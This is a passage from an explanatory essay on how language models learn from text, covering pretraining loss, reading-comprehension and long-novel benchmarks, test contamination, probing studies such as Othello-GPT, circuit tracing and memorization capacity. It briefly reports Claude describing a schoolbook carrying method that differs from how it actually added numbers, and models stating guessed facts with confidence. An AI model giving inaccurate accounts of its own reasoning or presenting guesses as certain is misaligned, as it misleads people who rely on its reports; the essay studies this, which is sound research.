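"The skates that Maria bought in Paris, the capital of France, were useless on gravel, so she moved the race to the road."

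After "the capital of", the model does best if it gives "France" a high probability, which rewards knowing a fact. After the next comma, the right word is "were" rather than "was" because the verb agrees with "skates", not "France", so this prediction rewards knowing grammar. For the last word, "sand", "grass" or "road" would be grammatical, but the model does better if it can infer that Maria wants a surface on which small wheels roll easily, which is almost what the fourth-grade question asks for. Nobody has to label these predictions as being about facts, grammar or inference.

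The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave "road" one chance in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. If it gave one chance in four, the penalty is about 1.4. A model that has learned only that races often take place on roads will do somewhat better than one that knows nothing, and a model that also connects wheels with gravel can do better still. A model can therefore start with no knowledge and improve gradually, whereas NELL had to decide whether to accept each belief.

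Pretraining also differs from NELL in how errors are corrected. NELL trained itself on its own beliefs, so its mistakes became training examples. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the word the writer actually used. A model that mistook browser cookies for baked goods would predict the next words on a page about browsers badly, and training would adjust its parameters to reduce the error.

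Training a model to predict text doesn't guarantee that its predictions are true. If enough pages repeat that Al Gore invented the Internet, the model lowers its penalty by predicting that claim. A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the model inferred anything, since it might predict "road" only because the word often appears near "race".

Aristo comes closest to testing this explanation, because its older and newer solvers took the same exams. But the language-model solvers had also trained on thousands of exam questions and received relevant sentences from a search program, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining alone.

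### How Russell's expectations held up

Russell suspected in 2019 that no single breakthrough would turn the downward spiral into an upward one. He thought a good deal of hand-coded knowledge "would certainly help". He also hoped for better handling of uncertainty about what words mean, and for richer ways to represent facts, which could cover causes, complex events and other people's beliefs.

Hand-coded knowledge turned out to matter least. It still helped the Todai Robot with pronunciation in 2019, but seven years later ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, scored 90% on the University of Tokyo's English exam. Russell was more accurate about representations, since triples were clearly too simple. He didn't predict that models would form richer representations by themselves during training, like the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude. But he had noticed a hint of this in image recognition,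 where networks with very simple learning algorithms discovered useful features such as eyes, legs and stripes. He called this success "intriguing" and thought that understanding it might help machines learn scientific concepts.

Russell's rejection of a purely data-driven route concerned scientific discovery rather than reading. On page 83, he discusses the physicists who detected the merger of two black holes in 2015. A purely data-driven machine would have to reach that conclusion from everything people have ever seen and heard, without any prior knowledge of physics, and Russell writes that "it cannot be done". The physicists could do it because they started from concepts such as mass and force, which earlier scientists had worked out and written down.

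The success of language models doesn't refute this, because they learn from text, into which people have already put the concepts, rather than from raw sights and sounds. That fits Russell's account of how knowledge accumulates, though it blurs his contrast between learning from data and building on what others know. His objection also doesn't limit what a machine could discover if it started from the written record, as the physicists did.

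## Reading tests, from single paragraphs to whole novels

An entrance exam tests both reading and subject knowledge, so a machine that is weak in one can make up for it with the other. A reading comprehension test is meant to isolate reading by supplying a text and asking only about what it contains. For several years the best-known test of this kind was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2016. Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer was a string of words in the paragraph, so a program only had to mark where the answer began and ended.

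Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Exact match is the share of answers that match a person's answer word for word. The F1 score, which gives partial credit, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the program's words that are right) and recall (the share of the right words that the program found). If the accepted answer is "Denver Broncos" and the program marks "champion Denver Broncos", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

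In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft announced systems with exact-match scores of 82.4% and 82.7%, just above the human score of 82.3%, and some news outlets reported that machines now read better than people. But Rajpurkar and colleagues had calculated the human score by checking one crowdworker's answer to each question against the others' answers, so a person who marked "in 1066" where the others had marked "1066" lost the point. On F1, which gives partial credit for such answers, people scored about 91% and both systems scored lower.

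Robin Jia and Percy Liang had already found evidence of a deeper problem in 2017, when they ended SQuAD paragraphs with an extra sentence that looked relevant but didn't change the answer. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer as John Elway. When Jia and Liang added that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, a system that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean. The average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores also fell, but by much less.

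In 2018, Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton trained models on five reading tests with either the passage or the question missing. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories, models trained without the question got more than half the answers right. The Children's Book Test gives models 20 sentences of a story, but they did about as well with only the last one. Models had more trouble with SQuAD when either the passage or the question was missing.

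A system needed the paragraph to score well on SQuAD, but it could find many of the answers by looking for a phrase of the right type near words that resembled the question. A score shows how often a system is right on questions like those in the test, but whether it will be right on other questions depends on how it found the answers.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang made this shortcut unreliable in 2018 by adding over 50,000 questions that the paragraph seemed to answer but didn't. A strong system that scored 86% F1 on the original test scored 66% on the new version. Language models passed the human score on the new version within about a year.

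### Defining a concept and using it

Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a machine might misunderstand in ways no exam was designed to catch.

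The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant string 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and *f\** is the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any person who answers them all correctly must hold the interpretation *f\**. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages, if it answers a keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from *f\** elsewhere. An exam made of keystones is therefore valid for machines if they misunderstand only in the ways people do. This is nearly true by definition, but anyone who infers from a model's exam score that it understands the subject is assuming that the model misunderstands only in those ways.

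Mancoridis and colleagues tested the assumption by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognize examples of the same concepts, produce their own, and edit a text so that it did or didn't qualify as an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

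After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of the editing tasks. The reported failure rate for recognizing examples is higher, at 0.55, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to get this figure, so that guessing would score 1. The models gave the wrong answer a little over a quarter of the time, which is still poor for systems that had just defined the concept.

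Another test measured how often models contradict themselves. A model produced either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, and in a separate conversation had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, and o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did so in under 2%. But on a different automatic test, in which a model grades its own answers to questions it has made up, o3-mini did no better than average.

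These rates include cases like one from the second test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up a question about two people. The grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother. The model correctly answered that the two are third cousins, since they are great-grandchildren of brothers, but then graded its answer as wrong. It failed to apply a concept in grading that it had just used to answer, which would be strange in a person but is different from never having had the concept.

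The weakest part of the study is the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make, but they give no scores from people who took the same test. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy as carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it, and then miss it in a story about a friend's failing business. If a definition is a keystone, such students should not exist. The failure rates are good evidence that a correct definition is a weaker sign of understanding in a language model than one might think, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date as a measure of how often models fail.

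### What many comments say together

Each answer in SQuAD came from a single place in the text. A machine that read everything would also have to draw conclusions from a whole collection of texts, such as whether most studies of a drug found that it worked. *Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small version of this task, Text2DistBench, built from YouTube comments on 20 films and songs released between July and October 2025. A model reads 50 comments on one film or song. It then estimates, for example, what share are about the actors, the story, the visuals or the sound, or names the most common or second most common topic.

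They score an estimate by its total variation distance from the true shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ Σ |estimated share − true share|

Suppose the true shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the model outputs 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. The differences add up to 0.2. The distance is half of that, 0.1, and the score is one minus the distance, or 0.9.

All six models did much better than chance. GPT-5.1 was best at estimating shares and Gemini 2.5 Pro at naming the second most common answer. The models were best at questions about all the comments, such as how many were positive. They did worse on questions about only some of the comments, such as those about the actors, and worst on questions that combined topic and attitude.

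Errors in the answer key may explain part of this pattern. Several language models labeled each comment by majority vote, and human checkers found 95% of the labels correct. If only five of the 50 comments are about the sound, one wrong label changes the share of positive comments among them by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points for a question about all 50.

Guo and colleagues also ran a version of Kaushik and Lipton's check. When models saw only basic facts about a film and no comments, their guesses were often close to the true shares, even though the film had come out after the models were trained. This isn't very surprising, since people who comment on a trailer are often fans. But a high score therefore overstates how much a model got from the comments, which is better measured by how far the score rises when the model can read them.

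### Rooms described in words

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models form the kind of coherent picture that Russell thought ChatGPT lacked. It uses written descriptions of 100 simulated homes in eight languages, including English, German, Arabic and Thai. The easiest questions ask for a stated fact about an object. Harder ones require working out which direction something is in for a person who has turned around, locating things after someone has moved them, or giving a complete map of which object is in or on which.

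The thirteen models did far worse on questions that required them to change viewpoint. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on stated facts and 23% on viewpoint. In each language, every model that could handle the simple facts scored less than half as high on viewpoint questions. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 90% on a yes-or-no question about rotation in English but between 0% and 3% in most other languages. The 90% probably reflects a habit of answering a certain way in English, since a model that had worked out the layout of the room should not depend so heavily on the language of the question.

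Pan and colleagues then gave the questions to people, who scored 0% on hard viewpoint questions in all eight languages. On questions about moved objects, people averaged about 41%, while GPT-4o got 52% in English. Pan and colleagues conclude that text itself limits performance, because it is hard to keep a whole room in mind from a description. That seems likely for people. It less obviously explains the models' errors, since models have the full description in the context window throughout and can fail the same question for a different reason.

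The test shows that neither people nor machines can do this reliably from text alone without working it out on paper. Because people score zero on it, it can't show that machines lack something people have. Asking models to write out their reasoning step by step didn't always help. It raised DeepSeek's viewpoint score by 32 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. Pan and colleagues left models that reason at length by default, which are the most likely to do better, for later work.

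### One planted sentence and a whole book

When developers began to offer context windows long enough for a book, they usually relied on the "needle in a haystack" test to show that models could use them. In Greg Kamradt's original 2023 version, the needle was a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and the haystack was a collection of essays, mostly about startups. The model had to answer a question about the sandwich.

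Models can now do this almost perfectly, even with several needles. In one of OpenAI's tests, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a specified one, such as the third. The programmer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the eight-needle test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text and 96.3% with 512,000 to a million.

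A needle is easy to find partly because it is out of place. Nothing else in the essays is about sandwiches, and the answer doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Readers of a novel, however, may have to connect a remark in chapter 2 with a lie in chapter 30, when neither stands out from the text around it.

In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) designed NoCha, a test of this kind of reading. They recruited people who had recently read a novel for pleasure and paid most of them to write pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differed only in the false detail. They collected 1,001 pairs about 67 books. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, and the average length was 127,000 tokens. A model receives the whole book and one claim, and must label the claim true or false.

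NoCha's website gives an example from Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character called Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the supposed key is actually the cure for a poison. A search for "key" and "portal" would find the passages where the characters discuss it as a key, which would mislead anyone who had missed the twist.

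A model gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing each label at random scores 25%. A model that calls every claim true gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs, which explains how several models scored below chance.

The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4%, and every model with openly available weights scored below 25%. GPT-4 Turbo, which had found every needle in a basic haystack test at this length, got 40.2%. Karpinska and colleagues had a sample of the pairs sorted by how much of the book a reader needs to check them. The models averaged 59.8% on pairs that needed only a sentence or two and 41.6% on pairs that needed the whole book. Since they often failed on the easy pairs too, combining distant passages explains only part of the difficulty, and a relevant sentence in a novel seems to be harder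 to find than one planted for a haystack test.

GPT-4o and human readers were scored differently, which makes the gap between them look larger than it is. Other readers of six of the books checked 152 single claims and agreed with the original labels on 97.4%, while GPT-4o's 55.8% is the share of pairs in which it labeled both claims correctly. If mistakes on the two claims in a pair were independent, GPT-4o would have labeled about 75% of single claims correctly, and the readers would have got about 95% of pairs right. The gap is still large on either measure. But the readers had also chosen these books for themselves, and people might remember less of a long novel they didn't enjoy.

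### Newer models and longer novels

Later tests suggest that models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels, some close to a million tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from mid-2025, answered 79.6% correctly with the whole book in its context window. The highest meaningful score is probably around 95%, because Du and colleagues checked 100 of the questions and answers by hand and found problems with five.

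SagaScale also compares different ways of reading with the same model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received only the three short passages that a search program judged most similar to the question, it scored 50.1%. When it could search up to eight times and choose its own search terms, it scored 60.6%. With the whole book, it scored 19 points higher than with repeated searching and almost 30 points higher than with a single search. The three passages totaled only about 1,500 tokens, though, and a search that returned more text might have done better. NoCha found a smaller gap in the same direction. On the pairs that all the leading models attempted, GPT-4o scored 58.2% with the whole book and 51.0% with only the 50 most relevant excerpts.

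No context window can hold all the world's books, so the weakness of searching matters for Russell's forecast. In SagaScale, models were also less accurate when they made more searches. Du and colleagues suggest that harder questions need more searches, and that each search adds irrelevant text that could mislead the model.

Whether models read worse as a text gets longer seems to depend on the model. In SagaScale, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less accurate as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed about the same up to a million tokens. *LongNovel*, a test by researchers at East China Normal University, iQIYI and other institutions, shows a similar pattern on a different task. Models read 16,000 to 100,000 tokens of fiction and decide whether a summary contains errors, such as a wrong name or a reversed cause. The score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the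 share of faulty summaries a model catches and the share of sound ones it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5.

At 100,000 tokens, the best model in *LongNovel* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 0.83, up from 0.785 at 16,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.755 to 0.67. GPT-5.2-chat went from 0.785 to 0.74, but there were only 100 summaries at the longest length, and its 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.65 to 0.82. *LongNovel* describes a general downward trend, but its figures don't establish one for the two strongest models.

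Some of the difficulty in LongNovel has little to do with the length of the texts. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.48 at 100,000 tokens, no better than a coin flip. After training on a few thousand other examples from the benchmark, it scored 0.76, about the same as GPT-5.2-chat, a much larger model. It probably learned what kinds of errors the test contains rather than how to read novels that well. Other language models had inserted many of those errors on instruction. In some failures that *LongNovel* describes, a model reported an error in a summary and then proposed a correction identical to the original sentence.

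### Answers scattered over many documents

Unlike tests on a single novel, the University of Pennsylvania's *MoNaCo*, from 2026, has 1,315 questions whose answers are scattered across Wikipedia. One question is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. It is easy to understand, but answering it means looking up every party in every country, which takes the equivalent of 719 pages. The typical question needs about 12 documents, but the average is 43 because a few need hundreds.

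Many of the answers are lists, so F1 here compares items instead of words. If the right answer lists ten parties and a model names eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67. OpenAI's o3 did best of 15 models, with an F1 of 61.2% and perfect answers to 38.7% of the questions. The difference matters in practice because a count based on an incomplete list may be wrong even if most of the list is right.

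The researchers then gave models all the documents they needed, and F1 rose by about 10 points, from nearly 49% with no documents to 58.7%. Without documents, the models had relied on what they retained of Wikipedia and whatever they could infer or guess. When a keyword search supplied the documents, which were sometimes only partly relevant, the models did worse than with none, even though the researchers had instructed them to ignore anything irrelevant. Jia and Liang's systems had much the same trouble with one extra sentence.

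Newer models are better at this but still have trouble. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit, tested the flagship models of six companies on questions they had to answer as agents. All six did worse when the evidence was buried than when it was clean. The loss ranged from 4 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to almost 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 85.2% to 67.5%. The ranking also changed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.5 points on clean evidence but lost to it by one point on buried evidence. Someone using the clean scores to choose a model for reading a large, messy collection could easily pick the wrong one.

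Work that exceeds the context window poses another difficulty. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier models handled it by summarizing the session so far, while the new model preserves and retrieves earlier material differently. A summary has to be written before it is clear which details will matter later. This works badly for detective stories, because the clue is usually a detail that seemed unimportant when it appeared.

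### When the test is in the training text

Reading tests depend on the reader not having seen the answers. This is hard to ensure with language models, because their training text may include the book, discussions of it or the test itself. This problem, called contamination, is worst for famous novels. One earlier test used novels with character names and other key details changed to disguise them. When Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from them, it identified the original novels and what had changed.

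NoCha avoids this by using new books and keeping most of its claims secret. This protection weakens over time, since a novel from 2023 has by now collected three years of reviews and fan discussion, and later models may have been trained on much of it. NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models* reports that the team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024. Updating such a test isn't very expensive, as the original 1,001 pairs cost $3,330, but someone has to keep doing it. Text2DistBench automates the updates by collecting comments on films released at least six months after a model's training data ends.

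SagaScale uses older books and removes questions instead. Du and colleagues asked four strong models every question without the book and discarded any that at least one model answered correctly. They kept 1,124 of the original 11,584 questions, and this step accounted for most of the removals. Without the books, no model got more than 11.7% of the remaining questions right.

The filter shows that models can't answer these questions from memory alone, but memory may still help when they have the text. A model that can recall roughly how *Great Expectations* ends can more easily find the relevant passages and pick out the details that matter, as a person can on a second reading. Newer models may also have memorized more than the four used for filtering. Comparing scores on famous and obscure books of the same length, or on a well-known novel and a new one of similar difficulty, could show whether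 memory helps.

If Russell's forecast came true, contamination would be unavoidable, because a machine that had read everything would have read every existing test and every existing book a test could be about. Its scores on old texts would reflect a mixture of reading and remembering. For many purposes that would be fine, because a doctor who remembers the right page is as useful as one who looks it up. But testers would have to keep writing new material to find out whether the machine could read something it hadn't seen before.

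### Questions without an answer key

All these tests need answers that people can agree on. NoCha's designers checked every pair of claims and resolved any that seemed subjective with the people who wrote them. SagaScale discards passages of criticism and interpretation before a model writes any questions, then keeps only the objective questions. This helps make the scores reliable, but it excludes much of what people discuss after finishing a novel, such as whether the narrator is honest with herself or whether the ending is happy.

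Questions of interpretation have no single right answer, but some answers are better than others. A reader who thinks that *Pride and Prejudice* is mainly about the price of land has missed something, but it would be difficult to write a false claim for a NoCha pair that exposed the mistake. A model might do very well on facts about the plot and still offer readings that any good student would find shallow, or do badly on the facts and still say something interesting, and the scores give little reason to expect either.

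Tests could grade the reasons as well as the answers. Under NoCha's main instructions, models give a short explanation before each verdict, and Karpinska and colleagues found that the explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right. A model that answers "false" because it confused two characters gets the same credit as one that followed the plot. Counting the explanations would have made the 2024 scores even lower.

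Grading explanations takes longer than checking labels and requires a grader who has read the book. Du and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade answers to SagaScale's questions, and it agreed closely with human graders (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). But those were mostly short factual answers that the grader could compare with a key. To grade an argument about what a book means, the grader would also have to read well, and if the grader is another language model, we first need to know how well it reads.

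Russell's Watergate example also calls for judgment, but there the answer key eventually arrived, in August 1974, when Nixon resigned.

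## What training on text leaves inside a model

Russell based his doubts about ChatGPT's picture of the world on the answers that models give, and reading test scores are based on answers too. But anyone who has a model's parameters can record every number it computes, so researchers can also look for such a picture directly in those numbers.

### A game board inside a network

The clearest results come from a setting small enough to check completely, the board game Othello, in which two players place discs and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "C5, D6". Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square a player can choose, and its training data did not state that there was a board or that C4 is next to C5. After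 training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

The model hadn't simply memorized the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and it still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate program used to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. Here, the probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with roughly 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

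A network can contain information that it never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations partway through the computation until the probe's output differed by one square, for instance from white to black, and then let the model continue. Its list of legal moves for the changed board contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with the 2.68 it would have contained if the change had had no effect. The method worked even on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, for which the model can't have memorized any replies.

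The successful probes were small neural networks, so they might have been computing the board state themselves. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes did poorly because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so it represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next. Linear probes can easily recover the board in those terms.

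Some of the board is easy to guess from the list of moves, though. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated the accuracy of a simple predictor based on who placed each disc, ignoring all flips. It got 80% of squares right, more than the linear probe for black and white, so that probe's score isn't evidence that the model represents the board. When the squares were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead, the simple predictor got 81% and the linear probe 99%, which is hard to explain unless the model keeps track of flips.

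The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. So predicting a sequence can lead a network to model whatever produced it. But a newspaper leaves out most of the world, unlike a list of Othello moves, which determines the state of every square.

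### Maps made from names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for something similar in models trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of 0.91). Other probes predicted when historical figures had died, with an R² of 0.84. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the R² was only 0.36.

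These scores might overstate what the model contains. If the model represented only which country each place is in, a probe could learn the countries' locations from its own training and still draw a fairly good map. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. The probe then tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving out a place's country raised this error from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for guessing. They called this weak evidence that the geography was in the model.

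Place names also contain clues, since a reader who has never heard of a town can often guess the region from an ending such as "-ville" or "-abad". Garg found that the letter combinations in the names alone gave an R² of 0.61. He proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining distance it covers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score from the simple clues, and the ceiling is the best possible score, here 1. For the largest model, the probe covers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77%, of the distance between them, so most of the world map result holds up. For New York, borough names and street numbers gave an R² of 0.33, about the same as the probe, so that result does not hold up.

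Garg also rechecked a study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. A probe trained on comparisons between numbers was 97% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. A classifier that used only the wording did no better than chance. Some models therefore seem to represent whether a simple statement is true in a way that carries over from one subject to another. A model that learns from text full of errors might be able to predict a common falsehood and still represent it as false.

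### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

Russell's reader has to put separate facts together as well as know where things are. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in simple cases. A single neuron in such a model is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. So the researchers built a substitute model in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons, using the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Many features stand for something recognizable, such as Texas. For a given input, the researchers can draw a graph of which features influenced which.

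One input was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". This is evidence that the model had not simply memorized the sentence. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps.

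Etzioni's systems needed an explicit rule to combine two facts this way. Claude learned to do it by predicting text, though both facts here are extremely common.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation used the same features in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", taken from an English sentence, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. English was still something of a default. Russell had hoped for a machine that could combine statements across all languages, and shared features would make that much easier. But the experiment used some of the most common words, and it doesn't show that a fact found only in the model's Thai training text would be available in English.

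The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the inputs the researchers tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The examples show that a model can reason in steps without writing them down, but they don't show how often it does.

### Maps or rules of thumb

A rival view is that models contain a collection of rules of thumb, each of which works in familiar cases, and that researchers find maps because they look for them. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the same study. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated a total near 92 and separately worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

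But a rule of thumb can be quite general. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in an academic citation, where it helped predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. The citation didn't spell out a sum, so the model had to combine the volume number with the approximate year the journal began.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a model trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths very well. The researchers then gave it a little information about the forces between the bodies and let it extrapolate. The forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law rather than Newton's. Its accurate predictions of the paths had not required the right physics, so such a model might be badly wrong about how doubling a planet's mass would change the orbits.

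That model saw only orbits, so it resembles the purely data-driven physicist that Russell thought impossible. A language model has also read Newton, but it doesn't necessarily use what it has read. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) compared language models with a program that had an explicit model of its surroundings, giving both the same written description of some planning tasks. The language models made more invalid moves, lost track of the current state and didn't look far enough ahead. The paper warns against generalizing from this, and it also reports that a working simulator could be extracted from text alone. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) summarizes the wider evidence similarly, reporting that models do pick up structures such as game boards and coordinates but often fail when they have to track changes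 over several steps.

The two views can be reconciled, since Othello-GPT might use many small rules to maintain an internal representation of the board. For decisions, it matters more whether the rules keep working in situations unlike those in the training text, and the evidence on that is poor for anything much more complicated than a board game. Most of the detailed studies also examined models from 2024 or earlier.

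### How much a model can hold

A second kind of experiment measures, in bits, how much a model keeps from its training. A bit is the amount of information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so storing one person's date takes about 16 bits, and storing all the facts about that person takes a little under 50. Because the facts were random, a model couldn't infer them and had to store them. With enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the facts about roughly four million people.

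Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of biographies. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. A model that gives a string a high probability makes it possible to write the string down in fewer bits, and the saving is what the model has memorized:

bits memorized = 704 − (−log₂ of the probability the model gives the string)

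As the researchers added strings, the total rose until the model was full, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The two figures differ partly because the tasks do. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of the training data that a model retained, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, which a model had to attach to the right name and recognize in many different wordings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used another variation on the design of Morris and colleagues, in which models memorized random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure may also depend on model size. The largest model that Morris and colleagues filled with random strings had about 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times larger.

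Even so, the estimates are close enough for a rough comparison with Russell's library. All 150 million books come to about 15 trillion tokens, or 60 trillion characters at four characters per token. English prose carries roughly one bit of information per character, since a good reader can predict much of each word from what came before, so the library contains about 60 trillion bits. A model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bits each, holds 2 trillion bits, or one thirtieth of that. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it holds about one seventeenth.

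Smaller models fall much further short. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, as much text as all those books contain. Even at the higher rate, it could keep only about one part in 2,000 of that text.

These fractions apply to storing the exact words, but a reader can know a book without being able to recite it. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20 billion words without repetition, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or at most 0.7 bits per word. If all books were as dense, their 11 trillion words would contain up to 8 trillion bits, still about four times what the trillion-parameter model can hold. But many books repeat one another, and novels probably contain fewer facts than textbooks, so the real total could be much lower. A very large model may have room for most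 of the knowledge in these books, though not for their full text.

A model's inability to store everything it reads may even help it handle new text. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to improve on text they hadn't seen. One explanation is that a full model can make room only by storing what different passages have in common.

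### Facts that appear only once

How much a model stores depends on how often each fact appears in training, as well as on the model's capacity. The models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wordings, but only 1 bit per parameter after 100 times. One pass through the training text can easily include a thousand mentions of the capital of the United States. The year a parish bridge fell down, recorded in one local history, appears only once, far less often than any fact in the experiments.

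Surrounding text makes this worse. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, with none of the useful facts in it, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less of them than without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss fell to a factor of 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as one might label pages with the name of a reliable website, cut the 20-fold loss to a factor of two. The model learned to favor the marked text without being told what the marker meant. It is hard to see how anyone could label the whole library like this, because the parish history is useful to almost no one except the person asking about the bridge.

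Ordinary facts are also hard to memorize. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) quotes an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize everything in Wikidata, a public database of short factual statements. This is less optimistic than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks, which covers different material.

When a model has stored too little to answer a question, it often answers anyway. Suppose it has learned only that a bridge probably fell in the 1870s. During pretraining, it does best by spreading probability over those years. If someone asks for the date, it may answer "The bridge fell in 1874" because that year has a 12% probability and the others slightly less. That sentence looks exactly like one it would give if 1874 had a probability near 100%.

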